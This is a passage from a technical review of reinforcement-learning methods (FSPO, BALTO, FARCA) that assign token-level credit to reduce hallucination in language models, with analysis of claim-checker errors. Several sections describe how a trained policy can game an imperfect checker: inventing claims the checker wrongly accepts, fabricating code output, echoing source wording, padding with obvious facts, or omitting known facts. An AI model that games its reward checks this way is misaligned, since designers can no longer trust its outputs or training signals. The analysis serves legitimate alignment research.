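The missing blame matters less if the model decides on the error at the wrong word itself. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) measured the probabilities nine instruction-tuned models gave to possible first tokens of a short answer. In 16% to 47% of wrong answers, the model gave at least 20% probability to tokens that could begin the right answer. The share was highest in the largest models. Such a model may need only a small correction at that word, which localized credit supplies. But the measure is generous because it considers only first tokens. A model that wrote "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith" is counted because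 both names begin with "Adam", and about 80% of the counted cases were like this. When the first token also had to be wrong, the share fell to between 2.9% and 10.2% of all wrong answers.

Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, found signs in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, that an error can begin before the wrong word appears. For 27 of 61 prompts, repeated sampling gave both true and false completions, and the two kinds usually separated at the first generated token. Copying internal activations from a false run into a true one made the output false in up to 87.5% of trials. Copying in the other direction corrected at most 33.3%, compared with 10.4% for sampling again. The experiment used 24 trials per setting, and completions that begin with different words will differ at the next step whether or not the first word determined if the claim would be true. Still, if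 errors are this hard to correct once begun, a penalty on the final wrong word falls after the tokens that led to it.

The case for localized credit is strongest when the model has a source document. The document contains the right figure, so starting the sentence was reasonable and only the number is wrong. When the model answers from memory and has never learned the number, the mistake was starting a sentence that required one.

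### Is the update the gradient of anything?

An ordinary policy-gradient update follows the gradient of the expected total reward for a response. The update from direct credit is not, in general, the gradient of any objective that a designer could write down and inspect.

In the revenue example, let p be the probability that the model starts a phrase requiring a figure, and q the probability that the figure is then true. A separate parameter controls each. The expected score is −p(1 − q), which rises if the model lowers p or raises q. Direct credit doesn't change p, but it raises q at a rate proportional to p, because the model can be penalized only when it writes a figure.

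A walk that ends where it started shows that no hill has these slopes. The walk starts at p = 0.9 and q = 0.2. Raising q to 0.8 gives a climb of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Lowering p to 0.1 doesn't change the height, because there is no slope in that direction. Returning q to 0.2 gives a descent of 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, and returning p to 0.9 again leaves the height unchanged. The walk ends at its starting point but 0.48 higher, which is impossible on any surface.

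Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, prove a general version. Software commonly discounts the later rewards in each action's return but omits the discount that the exact gradient also applies to the updates for later actions. For every discount factor below 1, including 0, they construct a task where the resulting update is not the gradient of any function. At a discount factor of 0, each action gets credit only for its own immediate reward, which is the same as direct credit if the label depends only on the text so far.

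They also show that such updates can lead to the worst possible policy. In their example, an agent makes two choices and uses the same probability of picking option 1 for both. Option 1 earns +1 the first time and −2 the second, while option 2 earns −1 and then +2. The second choice also decides whether a final reward is +100 (option 1) or −100 (option 2). Always picking option 1 earns 99 in total. But if each choice gets credit only for its own reward, the −2 outweighs the +1, and training drives the agent towards always picking option 2, which earns −99. The shared probability is relevant to language models because they use the same parameters in every context.

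These examples show what can happen, but an update can still improve an objective without being its gradient, as Nota and Thomas point out. In the revenue example, direct credit raises the expected score by making the figures more accurate, but it never teaches the model to write fewer of them. Nota and Thomas add that methods using the shortcut have worked well in practice, for reasons nobody has fully explained.

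Editing advantages is safer when every token in a response keeps the same weight. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, consider tasks where a response is either right or wrong and the policy succeeds with probability ρ. Suppose a method gives total weight ω₊(ρ) to the average gradient of the correct responses and −ω₋(ρ) to that of the wrong ones. With many samples and no clipping, its updates climb a function F of the success rate with slope

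F′(ρ) = ω₊(ρ)/ρ + ω₋(ρ)/(1 − ρ)

For GRPO, F is 2 arcsin(√ρ). It rises with ρ, so on each prompt it reaches its maximum where the success rate ρ does. Its slope is about 7.1 at a success rate of 2% and 2 at 50%, so GRPO weights hard prompts more heavily than plain reward maximization does. The proof relies on the average log-probability gradient of whole correct responses being equal to ∇ρ/ρ. It can't use this identity when tokens in the same response have different weights.

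### FSPO: changing the sign sentence by sentence

Li and Ng (2025) introduced Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO) in *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (first released as *The Hallucination Dilemma*). The method is for models that write out their reasoning before answering. A checker compares each sentence of the reasoning with passages from Wikipedia and scores it 1 if they support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither. The response's reward is the average of these scores, plus 1 if the final answer is correct.

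GRPO turns this reward into an advantage A for the whole response. FSPO then gives every token in a supported sentence +|A| and every token in a contradicted sentence −|A|. Tokens in neutral sentences, such as "Wait, let me check", keep A.

Suppose a response gets the final answer wrong but has two supported sentences, one contradicted and one neutral. Its reward is 0 + (1 + 1 − 1 + 0)/4 = 0.25. If the group's average reward is 0.85 and its standard deviation is 0.5, the response's advantage A is −1.2. The supported sentences get +1.2, and the other two get −1.2. Ordinary GRPO would have given −1.2 to every token, including those in the supported sentences.

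The verdict determines only the sign of a sentence's advantage, and the size still depends on the other responses in the group. In a response with an advantage of −0.1, the same false sentence would get only −0.1. A false sentence in an average response therefore gets much less correction than one in a very good or very bad response. FSPO also reinforces a supported sentence even if it is irrelevant or led the model to the wrong conclusion.

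Li and Ng argue that training on final answers alone encourages hallucination in three ways. First, when the model is right with a small probability p, most samples give no gradient and a few give a large one. The gradient's variance, proportional to p(1 − p), shrinks as p does, but its ratio to the squared average gradient, (1 − p)/p, grows and reaches 99 at a success rate of 1%. Second, they argue that a model must stay fairly random to find right answers under these conditions, which raises the risk of false statements. Their proof assumes a minimum level of exploration instead of deriving it. Third, a model that always gives the same wrong answer gets a reward of 0 every time and has no gradient to follow.

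FSPO helps with the last problem when several wrong responses differ in the accuracy of their reasoning, because their rewards then differ too. When all the responses in a group earn the same reward, A is 0 and so is the update, by Li and Ng's own formula. Their claim that any supported or contradicted sentence guarantees a non-zero update is therefore false in that case.

They trained three small models on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 mathematical problems. These are the scores, in percent, on three tests of factual accuracy and one of mathematics:

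| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 38.2 → 58.4 | 48.0 → 83.0 | 39.5 → 52.0 | 35.7 → 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 → 54.0 | 38.4 → 64.7 | 32.0 → 50.0 | 51.6 → 74.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4 → 41.1 | 36.7 → 67.1 | 12.2 → 42.0 | 33.1 → 68.3 |

The gains are large, but they include everything the models learned from reinforcement learning, not just the effect of the sign changes. A better test compares FSPO with GRPO trained on the same combined reward. FSPO stayed ahead throughout training on both MATH-500 and HaluEval-QA, where the model judges which of two given answers is true. This is good evidence that localized signs helped on those two tests. FSPO's reasoning also had a higher factuality score than that of GRPO trained without the factuality reward, at a similar length.

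### BALTO: equal amounts of blame and credit

*BALTO*, the method behind the "11.4%" example, drops the response-level advantage. Li and colleagues label a token as false if it belongs to the smallest wrong part of a claim, and as true if it belongs to a supported claim. All other tokens are neutral, including the correct words around an error. If overlapping claims give a token conflicting labels, it is labeled false.

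Let N⁻ be the number of false tokens in a response and N⁺ the number of true ones. The advantages are:

| Token | Advantage |
|---|---|
| False | −1 |
| True, in a response with at least one false token | N⁻/N⁺ |
| Neutral | 0 |
| Any token in a response with no false tokens | 0 |

In a response with 3 false tokens and 60 true ones, each true token gets an advantage of 3/60 = +0.05, so the positive advantages sum to +3 and balance the −3 from the false tokens. Li and colleagues say this balance moves probability from false content to true content instead of suppressing the whole response. The effect is less direct than that, because crediting a correct profit figure does not determine which words replace "11.4%".

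With 6 false tokens and 3 true ones, each true token gets 6/3 = +2. The paper assumes that false tokens are a small minority, and so states that all advantages lie within [−1, 1]. This assumption holds for most long answers but can easily fail for a short reply with two wrong names and a correct year.

The update also divides by the number of labelled tokens, which is 63 in the first, mostly accurate response and 9 in the second, mostly false one. After that division, a true token has a weight of about 0.0008 in the first response and 0.22 in the second, so a true token in the second receives about 280 times as much reinforcement.

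### What the rule teaches

BALTO gives error-free answers no reward, to avoid encouraging the model to add safe, redundant claims. But this means that an empty answer, or one that says only "Overall, it was a difficult year", is neither rewarded nor corrected, just like a detailed answer with no mistakes.

How sure must the model be before a figure is worth writing? Compare a figure that is true with probability p with a vague wording that the checker ignores. Call the ratio N⁻/N⁺ from the other claims r. The figure's expected advantage is approximately pr − (1 − p), and the vague wording gets 0, so the updates favor the figure when

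p > 1/(1 + r)

The threshold is about 95% when r = 0.05 and 33% when r = 2. If the rest of the answer has no errors, r is 0 and any doubt counts against the figure. In the intended objective, the penalty λ for a false claim would be 1/r, which is 20 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. The reward therefore tolerates more guessing as an answer gets worse, which no designer would choose.

The words before the figure, "total revenue declined by", instead get +r if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. They therefore receive positive credit on average, however rarely the model gets the number right.

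BALTO's credits also cannot serve as ordinary rewards, although Li and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that PPO could use them that way. The balance rule makes the credits sum to zero in every response with at least one true token, so an answer with twenty errors would have the same total as one with none. The credits pass the equal-sum test, but with no other reward to preserve, PPO would have no objective. The model can learn from them in BALTO only because each token gets its own credit rather than the sum of the credits that follow.

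### The theory behind BALTO

Li and colleagues' strongest theoretical point is about groups in which nearly every response contains an error. With an all-or-nothing reward, GRPO's average update is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of an error-free response, so it approaches zero as p does. BALTO's is proportional to 1 − p, so it is largest when errors are most common and shrinks as they disappear. When only 1% of responses are error-free, the factor is about 0.1 for GRPO and 0.99 for BALTO.

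At the other extreme, GRPO's penalty for a rare error is −√(p/(1 − p)), which grows without limit as p approaches 1, while BALTO's penalty stays at −1. In a group of eight with one hallucinated response, GRPO's penalty is about −2.6, so the problem is less severe at this group size than in the limit. Rewarding the share of correct claims would also avoid much of the first problem, because a response with one error would score differently from one with five.

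A second theorem concerns noise. If token gradients have the same covariance and are not negatively correlated on average, BALTO's updates vary less than GRPO's whenever

4 × (average of N⁻ squared) < T

where T is the response length. For a 500-token response, this requires fewer than about 11 false tokens. The average in the paper's own pilot study comes to about 14, so the theorem gives no guarantee there. At that error rate, it can apply only to responses shorter than about 326 tokens. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a low proportion of errors is not enough. The theorem also leaves out clipping, length normalization, and the variation between responses with different labels.

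In the experiments, BALTO's gradients were much smaller than those of the response-level methods, with an average norm of 0.020 on one benchmark compared with 0.145 to 0.214. Some of that difference arises because BALTO gives most tokens an advantage of zero or close to it. Smaller updates are not necessarily more accurate, so the trained models' performance is better evidence.

### Results on three benchmarks

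Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B on three tasks that supply a document. ConFiQA contains deliberately counterfactual passages, so the model has to follow the text even where the text contradicts what it learned earlier. RAGTruth covers several kinds of writing from retrieved sources, and FinLLM-Eval contains financial questions.

Faithfulness is the share of responses without a single hallucinated claim. Informativeness is the share with at least as many claims as the untrained model's response to the same prompt. The Q-Score multiplies the two. The baselines were fine-tuning on corrected answers, DPO, FSPO, and GRPO with either an all-or-nothing reward or the share of correct claims. Each cell gives the Q-Score first, then faithfulness and informativeness, in percent:

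| Model and method | ConFiQA | RAGTruth | FinLLM-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-8B**, untrained | 68.2 / 68.2 / – | 40.4 / 40.4 / – | 34.6 / 34.6 / – |
| Fine-tuning | 48.4 / 71.2 / 68.0 | 37.5 / 56.2 / 66.7 | 34.0 / 48.1 / 70.7 |
| DPO | 61.2 / 72.8 / 84.0 | 6.1 / 52.4 / 11.6 | 24.9 / 41.4 / 60.2 |
| GRPO, all-or-nothing | 86.8 / 92.8 / 93.5 | 49.9 / 89.8 / 55.6 | 35.3 / 90.2 / 39.1 |
| GRPO, share correct | 90.0 / 94.5 / 95.2 | 67.9 / 92.0 / 73.8 | 46.9 / 91.7 / 51.1 |
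| FSPO | 92.2 / 94.8 / 97.3 | 62.1 / 73.1 / 84.9 | 48.7 / 59.4 / 82.0 |
| BALTO | 93.8 / 97.5 / 96.2 | 70.0 / 98.4 / 71.1 | 53.6 / 92.5 / 57.9 |
| **Qwen3-4B**, untrained | 80.3 / 80.3 / – | 62.2 / 62.2 / – | 57.1 / 57.1 / – |
| GRPO, all-or-nothing | 94.2 / 97.8 / 96.3 | 19.1 / 89.8 / 21.3 | 19.1 / 82.0 / 23.3 |
| GRPO, share correct | 81.7 / 88.0 / 92.8 | 47.4 / 93.1 / 50.9 | 34.1 / 78.2 / 43.6 |
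| FSPO | 94.4 / 95.8 / 98.5 | 50.0 / 87.3 / 57.3 | 33.2 / 77.4 / 42.9 |
| BALTO | 95.2 / 99.0 / 96.2 | 53.3 / 94.0 / 56.7 | 37.3 / 88.7 / 42.1 |

BALTO had the highest faithfulness in all six settings and the highest Q-Score of any training method. Its faithfulness lead over GRPO that used the share of correct claims as the reward ranged from less than 1 to more than 10 percentage points.

For Qwen3-4B, however, BALTO's Q-Score was lower than the untrained model's, at 53.3 versus 62.2 on RAGTruth and 37.3 versus 57.1 on FinLLM-Eval. The comparison is unfair to the trained models because the untrained model is its own reference, which makes its informativeness 100% by definition. If it wrote a second set of answers and 20% of them tied with the first set on the number of claims, the second set would score about 60%. BALTO's informativeness of 56.7% on RAGTruth therefore needn't mean that its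 answers became shorter. On FinLLM-Eval, its 42.1% does mean that most of its answers contained fewer claims. The measure only counts claims, so filler raises it as much as useful facts do.

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B checked claims during training and also evaluated the results, so the faithfulness scores could partly reflect errors it misses. Other measures mostly support BALTO. Under a fixed answer-matching rule, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on ConFiQA was 80.2% with BALTO, 74.4% with the best alternative and 70.6% before training. On the other two benchmarks, DeepSeek-v3.2 compared BALTO's answers with those of the alternatives. The alternative won less than half of the comparisons in 11 of 12 cases, although ties count against it. The exception was GRPO with the share of correct claims as its reward, which won 57.7% of comparisons for Qwen3-4B on FinLLM-Eval. BALTO's answers also overlapped most with the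 reference answers on MT-RAG, a set of multi-turn conversations.

### Changing one part at a time

Li and colleagues then varied the credit for true tokens, using Qwen3-8B. The cells give faithfulness and informativeness:

| Credit for each true token | ConFiQA | RAGTruth | FinLLM-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (N⁻/N⁺) | 97.5 / 96.2 | 98.4 / 71.1 | 92.5 / 57.9 |
| None | 91.3 / 92.2 | 86.0 / 64.0 | 78.2 / 36.1 |
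| Fixed at +0.3 | 84.0 / 93.2 | 56.0 / 81.3 | 40.6 / 62.4 |
| Fixed at +1 | 76.3 / 90.2 | 72.2 / 89.8 | 49.6 / 77.4 |

With no positive credit, the model made fewer claims, as expected when a false token gets −1 and no token gets a positive reward. Its faithfulness also fell, which the threshold argument doesn't predict. With a fixed +1, a claim has a positive expected reward if it is more than 50% likely to be true, and the model wrote more claims and more errors on RAGTruth and FinLLM-Eval. FSPO's symmetric +|A| and −|A| imply the same 50% threshold, and its scores on those two benchmarks similarly show many claims and comparatively low faithfulness. But a fixed +0.3, which should make the model more cautious than +1, produced lower faithfulness on both benchmarks, so the thresholds evidently explain only part of what happens in training.

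The balance is fairly delicate. On FinLLM-Eval, halving the positive credit lowered the Q-Score from 53.6 to 38.0, and doubling it gave 48.8.

Penalizing every token of a false claim, rather than only the wrong part, reduced the Q-Score from 53.6 to 38.6. Both faithfulness and informativeness fell, which makes this the best direct evidence for precise localization. It doesn't settle whether penalizing the opening phrase is a mistake, because the whole-claim penalty gives each word in that phrase a full −1 whatever its role, and it inflates N⁻, which raises the credit for true tokens elsewhere. A return-to-go would instead apply the expected penalty for the error to the opening phrase once. Li and colleagues did not test that version, and because all their tasks supply a document, penalizing the opening phrase would probably have added little.

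They also corrupted the labels at random. Missing 20% of the false tokens reduced the Q-Score to 48.7, while labelling 20% of the true tokens as false reduced it to 33.2. These two errors affect very different numbers of tokens. In a response with 3 false tokens and 60 true ones, missing 20% of the false tokens affects less than one token on average. Mislabelling 20% of the true tokens adds 12 wrong penalties to the 3 correct ones, and raises the credit for each of the remaining 48 true tokens from 0.05 to 0.31. A checker that is too strict can therefore do much more damage than one that is too lax by the same percentage.

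Human annotators reviewed 90 responses to measure how accurate the real labels were. They agreed with 98.4% of the claims the checker had extracted, and the checker had extracted 88.8% of the claims present. It flagged 92.4% of the hallucinated claims, but only 81.3% of the claims it flagged were hallucinated. In the claims it correctly flagged, 94.6% of the tokens it marked were wrong, and it marked 89.8% of the wrong tokens.

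Almost one in five flagged claims was therefore true, but the error rate among true claims is much lower than the 20% used in the noise test. If 10 of every 100 claims were hallucinated, the checker would flag about 11, of which about 2 would be true, or 2.4% of the 90 true claims. The errors in the noise test were also random, whereas a real checker may consistently reject the same kind of true statement, and a policy can learn to avoid that kind of statement.

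## Errors in the claim checker

Every threshold so far assumes that the checker is always right. Real checkers accept some false claims and reject some true ones, and these errors change which claims are worth making, even if the designer has combined the verdicts well and put the scores on the right tokens.

### How error rates move the threshold

Suppose the checker accepts a true claim with probability a and a false one with probability b. It then accepts a claim that is true with probability p with an overall probability of ap + b(1 − p). If an accepted claim earns +1 and a rejected one −1, including the claim raises the expected total when this probability exceeds one half. As long as a is greater than b, that means

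p > (0.5 − b)/(a − b)

If a rejected claim costs λ points, λ/(1 + λ) replaces the 0.5. The table shows how sure the model must be before a claim pays:

| Checker | a | b | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Equal errors | 0.9 | 0.1 | 50% | 81% | 100% |
| Lenient | 0.95 | 0.3 | 31% | 69% | 92% |
| Strict | 0.8 | 0.05 | 60% | 93% | never |

Equal errors cancel at λ = 1 but not at higher penalties. With the strict checker and λ = 9, a claim that is certainly true earns an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so the best policy makes no claims. In the earlier biography with five possible claims and λ = 3, this checker reduces the best answer from three claims to one, and the answer's value to the designer falls from 1.6 to 0.8.

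*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) is more reassuring about tasks where the model must give an answer, such as writing a program. In its mathematical model of GRPO, the direction of learning depends only on the sign of a − b. If the sign is positive, training takes longer than with a perfect checker but reaches the same final accuracy, and if it is negative, accuracy falls to zero. In an experiment that trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems with artificial checker errors, learning reversed at the predicted point.

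All three imperfect checkers in the table have an a − b of at least 0.65, so they are good enough by this standard. The results differ because a required answer competes only with other answers. Its expected reward is b + (a − b) × the chance that it is correct, and b is the same for every answer. An optional claim also competes with leaving it out, which earns 0 whatever the checker's error rates.

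The effect of these errors depends on the scoring rule. If the checker accepts true claims with probability a and false claims with a lower probability b, expected precision becomes b + (a − b) × the true expected precision, so the errors don't change which answer scores highest. Under the all-or-nothing rule, each extra claim multiplies the expected score by at most a. With a = 0.95, an answer with twenty claims that are certainly true has only a 36% chance of passing, so the model scores higher on average by leaving out facts it knows.

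A designer who knows a and b can correct for the checker's errors. With the lenient checker and λ = 1, a reward of +1.15 for each accepted claim and −1.92 for each rejected one gives true claims an average reward of +1 and false claims an average of −1. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of imperfect checkers, notes that such corrections become noisier as a − b shrinks. When the wrong labels followed the model's own mistakes, a related correction failed even though it used the true error rates.

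Published accuracy figures may not be enough to calculate a. The human review of BALTO's checker gives b = 0.076, but calculating a from its other figures requires knowing what share of claims are hallucinated. If 10% of claims are hallucinated, a is 0.98 and the threshold at λ = 1 is 47%. If half are, a is 0.79 and the threshold is 60%.

### Errors that training can find

The formula assumes that the checker's error rates depend only on whether a claim is true. Most checkers do worse on some kinds of claim than on others, so each kind has its own threshold. Suppose a checker accepts 5% of false claims in general but 60% of false claims about minor awards. If accepted claims earn +1 and rejected claims earn −1, inventing an award earns an expected 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, so the policy that maximizes reward invents as many as it can. If awards make up 2% of the model's false claims before training,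 the checker accepts 6.1% of false claims overall, which looks safe. If training raises their share to 80%, it accepts 49%.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of error on sums of decimal numbers, where a program can always tell whether an answer is right. Random errors mostly slowed training. Rejecting correct answers in a common format had a similar effect, because the model learned to avoid the format. But accepting every answer that contained a chosen word did lasting damage. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy reached 85.6% with a perfect checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python". The model put "Certainly" in front of mostly correct working, but when the word was "python" it wrote something resembling code and made up the output.

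These outcomes depended on how often the model already wrote the rewarded pattern and whether the pattern tended to accompany right answers. The error rate at the start of training did not predict them. In another test, the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the true one. Accepting them on only one side of the true answer did more harm than accepting them on both sides, even though it produced fewer errors at first. Using a perfect checker at every tenth step largely repaired the milder failures, but preventing collapse required using one at every second step.

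A policy does not always learn to exploit a checker's errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined naturally occurring errors, rather than artificial ones, in a set of programming tests. The tests accepted some wrong programs, which inflated the training reward, but these false acceptances did not increase over 800 steps and did not reduce accuracy on new problems.

In *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter claim checker and categorized its errors. On general claims, its most common error was to accept a claim because it shared words with the source. On scientific claims, 41.4% of its errors came from overcaution, where it rejected a claim unless the source stated every part of it explicitly. A policy rewarded by this checker could get false claims accepted by phrasing them in the source's words, and it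 would learn to avoid scientific claims that combine several findings. A larger checker should make fewer errors, but Rao and Callison-Burch also show a 7-billion-parameter checker rejecting "Water boils at 100C" because the document gave the temperature as 212F.

### Extraction, evidence and location

The software has to extract a claim from the answer before judging it, and this step can be very accurate. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 extracted claims and found one that misstated the answer and 13 that made no sense without their context. They also found three claims that the extractor had missed. BALTO's extractor missed a much larger share. If an extractor misses claims at random, every claim's expected reward shrinks by the same proportion and the threshold doesn't change. If it tends to miss claims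 in subordinate clauses or claims phrased as opinions, the model can put its doubtful facts there with less risk of a penalty.

Next, the checker searches for evidence, and *R2VC* (2026) lists several ways this can fail. The search may return an outdated page or one about a different person with the same name, or rank the right passage too low for the checker to use. It may also find only one of two facts needed from different pages. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a related error, in which the checker accepts a claim with several parts after finding evidence for only some of them.

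When the search finds nothing useful, the designer has to decide what an unverifiable claim should earn. Suppose the checker is always right when it has evidence. On a well-documented topic, it confirms 90% of true claims and refutes 20% of false ones, because an invented detail often leaves nothing to contradict it. On an obscure topic, it confirms 50% and refutes 10%. With +1 for a supported claim and −1 for a contradicted one, the thresholds are:

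| Reward for an unverifiable claim | Well-documented topic | Obscure topic |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 56% | 100% |
| −0.78 | 50% | 88% |
| 0 | 18% | 17% |

If claims the checker can neither confirm nor refute earn a reward of 0, the model gains by guessing on topics where wrong guesses are hard to refute. If they earn −1, it never gains by stating a fact about an obscure topic, however sure it is. No single value sets the confidence threshold for stating a claim at 50% on both kinds of topic. The problem is worse for sentences that were never meant as facts. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that treating every claim as verifiable can unfairly penalize examples and hypothetical cases.

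The last step is to locate the wrong tokens. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, asked four models to quote the wrong parts of mathematical solutions. When a model paraphrased instead of quoting, a repair procedure recovered the original words 98.1% of the time on average. Choosing the right words to quote was much harder, and on the MATH-500 problems the models' F1 scores against token labels from two stronger models ranged from 44% to 71%. If the software sums rewards over the response, a misplaced penalty still counts toward that response's total, but under direct credit it trains the model against correct words.

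### Models that check their own claims

In RLFH, the model being trained also checks its own statements. If it has learned a false claim, it is likely both to state it and to mark it true when checking, so b is highest for the errors the model is most likely to make. Each update also changes the checker, so a and b shift and training no longer has a fixed objective.

Rewarding a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers can make the rewards less accurate during training. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. Freezing the scorer may not help. In a study that rewarded a model's certainty about its own answers, the model exploited a frozen scorer at around step 100, but did not exploit a scorer that changed with the model during the full 150 steps.

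Some outside checking can prevent the collapse. In another study, correct labels for 20% of the problems were enough to prevent it when the researchers selected those problems deliberately, but not when they selected them at random. RLFH compares statements with retrieved Wikipedia passages, so it should be less vulnerable than methods that use no outside evidence, as long as the model judges the statements by the passages rather than by what it has already learned.

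### What splitting an answer leaves out

An answer's score can be misleading even when the checker judges every claim correctly. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained models to write biographies full of obvious or repeated facts. Mistral-7B's FActScore was 54.0% for normal biographies, 83.0% for obvious ones and 78.0% for repetitive ones. GPT-2 has far less factual knowledge, but it scored 82.2% by stating obvious facts.

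Core filters claims between extraction and checking. It first drops claims that don't follow from the answer's text. If one claim implies another, it keeps only one of the two. It also weights each claim by how surprising it would be to someone who knew only generic facts about the subject, such as "this is a person", and then chooses the set of claims with the highest total weight. With the filter, Mistral's normal biographies scored 49.6%, its obvious ones 36.2% and its repetitive ones 21.9%. GPT-2's obvious biographies scored 0.68%.

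These tests used Core for evaluation. A model trained with Core could still add surprising facts about a neighbouring subject, like the immigration law in the Leon Wildes answer, unless the designer also used Core's optional relevance check. Core also selects claims after reading the whole answer, so a later, more specific claim can displace an earlier one. Rewarding each selected claim at its last token would then break the timing condition.

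True claims can also mislead through their order. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark built from 1,303 correct summaries of books and television episodes. The researchers split each summary into events, shuffled them, and had a language model write a fluent account in the new order. In one example, a man's violence leads to a break-up, and the woman later goes on a date with someone else. When the date comes first, it seems to have provoked the violence.

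The researchers measured how often an evaluator scored the correct summary above the misleading one, where guessing gives 50%. FActScore did so 50.5% of the time, and the best evaluator, GPT-4o-mini reading the whole text, did so 64.2% of the time. Newer models would probably do better with the whole text, but a stronger model cannot fix a method that checks claims one at a time, because two texts with the same claims get the same score whatever order the claims are in. The researchers' own method, DoveScore, also checks the order of events and beat the existing claim-based methods by over 8%. It would still miss a falsehood that depends on omission. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) describes this problem, in which the evidence supports a claim locally but missing context defeats it.

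The size of the claims is another problem. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million excluding overseas departments." Splitting off "France has a population of 64.5 million" removes the date and the exclusion, which a checker may need. If the sentence is kept as one claim, one wrong detail makes the whole claim false. TriQua checks the main statement and its details together but scores each one separately, and it counts repeated details once. Its scores for 157 biographies had an average error of 0.082 against human scores, compared with 0.085 and 0.090 for two alternatives.

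If this kind of partial credit were used as a reward, the model could offset an error by adding correct dates and places. With +1 for each correct part and −1 for each incorrect one, a false statement with three correct details would earn +2. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the work it reviewed that guarantees splitting a claim preserves its truth.

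### FARCA: weighting verdicts by their reliability

*FARCA* gives doubtful verdicts less influence to limit the harm from wrong ones. It is for models that reason over supplied evidence before answering questions. In a pilot study of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's reasoning on 100 questions that require combining facts, steps with both true and false facts were common. Giving every fact in a step the same credit often rewarded false facts or penalized true ones.

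The method therefore begins with token provenance, a record of the tokens that expressed each fact. Rules fix problems such as repeated names and pronouns, and during training the software matched 98.3% of facts to their tokens. A separate verifier then gives each fact a support score h between 0 and 1, which becomes a signed score:

r = 2h − 1

To estimate whether the verdict is reliable, the software removes the evidence sentence most similar to the fact and runs the verifier again. Let Δ be the size of the change in r. A large Δ suggests that the verdict rested on that sentence. A small one suggests that the verifier relied on something else, such as how plausible the fact sounds. The reliability weight is

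w = 1/(1 + exp(−(Δ − μ)/τ))

with μ = 0.16, the median change on a calibration set, and τ = 0.2. The weight is 0.5 when Δ equals μ and about 0.31 when Δ is zero, so a verdict that ignores the removed evidence still has some influence.

The response's reward is +1 or −1 for the final answer, +1 or −1 for the format, plus the average of w × r over its facts. GRPO turns this into an advantage A for the whole response, and each fact's tokens receive a blend:

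(1 − w)A + w × r × |A|

Tokens that belong to several facts receive the average of their blends, and tokens outside any fact keep the advantage A. Suppose a response with A = +1 contains a fact with r = −0.9. If Δ is 0.8, w is 0.96 and the fact's tokens get −0.83. If Δ is zero, they get +0.41, so training reinforces the fact despite the negative verdict. A verdict can reverse the sign of the advantage only if w exceeds 0.5, which requires Δ to exceed μ. During training, Δ exceeded μ for 36.3% of facts, and the advantage changed sign on 10.7% of the facts' text spans.

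The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, in percent. The GRPO baseline rewards only answers and format. FaithRL is an earlier method that checks whole reasoning steps against the evidence.

| Method | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | HalluQA | HaluEval-QA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.3 | 30.4 | 16.4 | 23.6 | 32.2 |
| GRPO | 2.5 | 42.6 | 22.7 | 25.1 | 53.2 |
| FSPO | 1.6 | 35.5 | 19.3 | 23.7 | 36.2 |
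| FaithRL | 2.6 | 43.3 | 23.1 | 25.4 | 53.8 |
| FARCA | 3.6 | 45.4 | 25.8 | 26.7 | 63.2 |
| FARCA, credit shared across each sentence | 3.2 | 44.5 | 23.9 | 25.9 | 61.0 |
| FARCA, all weights set to 1 | 3.0 | 43.9 | 24.5 | 26.3 | 61.4 |
| FARCA, verdicts rounded to −1, 0 or +1 | 3.3 | 44.8 | 25.4 | 26.1 | 62.8 |

FARCA also scored best on all four factual tests with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. But its largest lead over GRPO was in mathematics, where training used ordinary GRPO without fact checks. Each reduced version of FARCA kept more than 7 points of that lead, so something the FARCA runs have in common probably produced most of it and may also have helped on the factual tests.

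The reduced versions are therefore a better test of each part. The full method averaged 25.4% on the four factual tests. Sharing credit across sentences reduced this to 24.4%, as did setting all weights to 1, while rounding the verdicts reduced it to 24.9%. Precise placement and the reliability weights each seem to help by only about one point, and repeated runs could change that.

### Can the reliability estimate survive training?

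In the pilot, three verifiers agreed with human labels more often when Δ was larger. This is good evidence that Δ indicates reliability in ordinary responses. But the weight is also part of the reward, so training can reward the policy for changing the facts Δ depends on.

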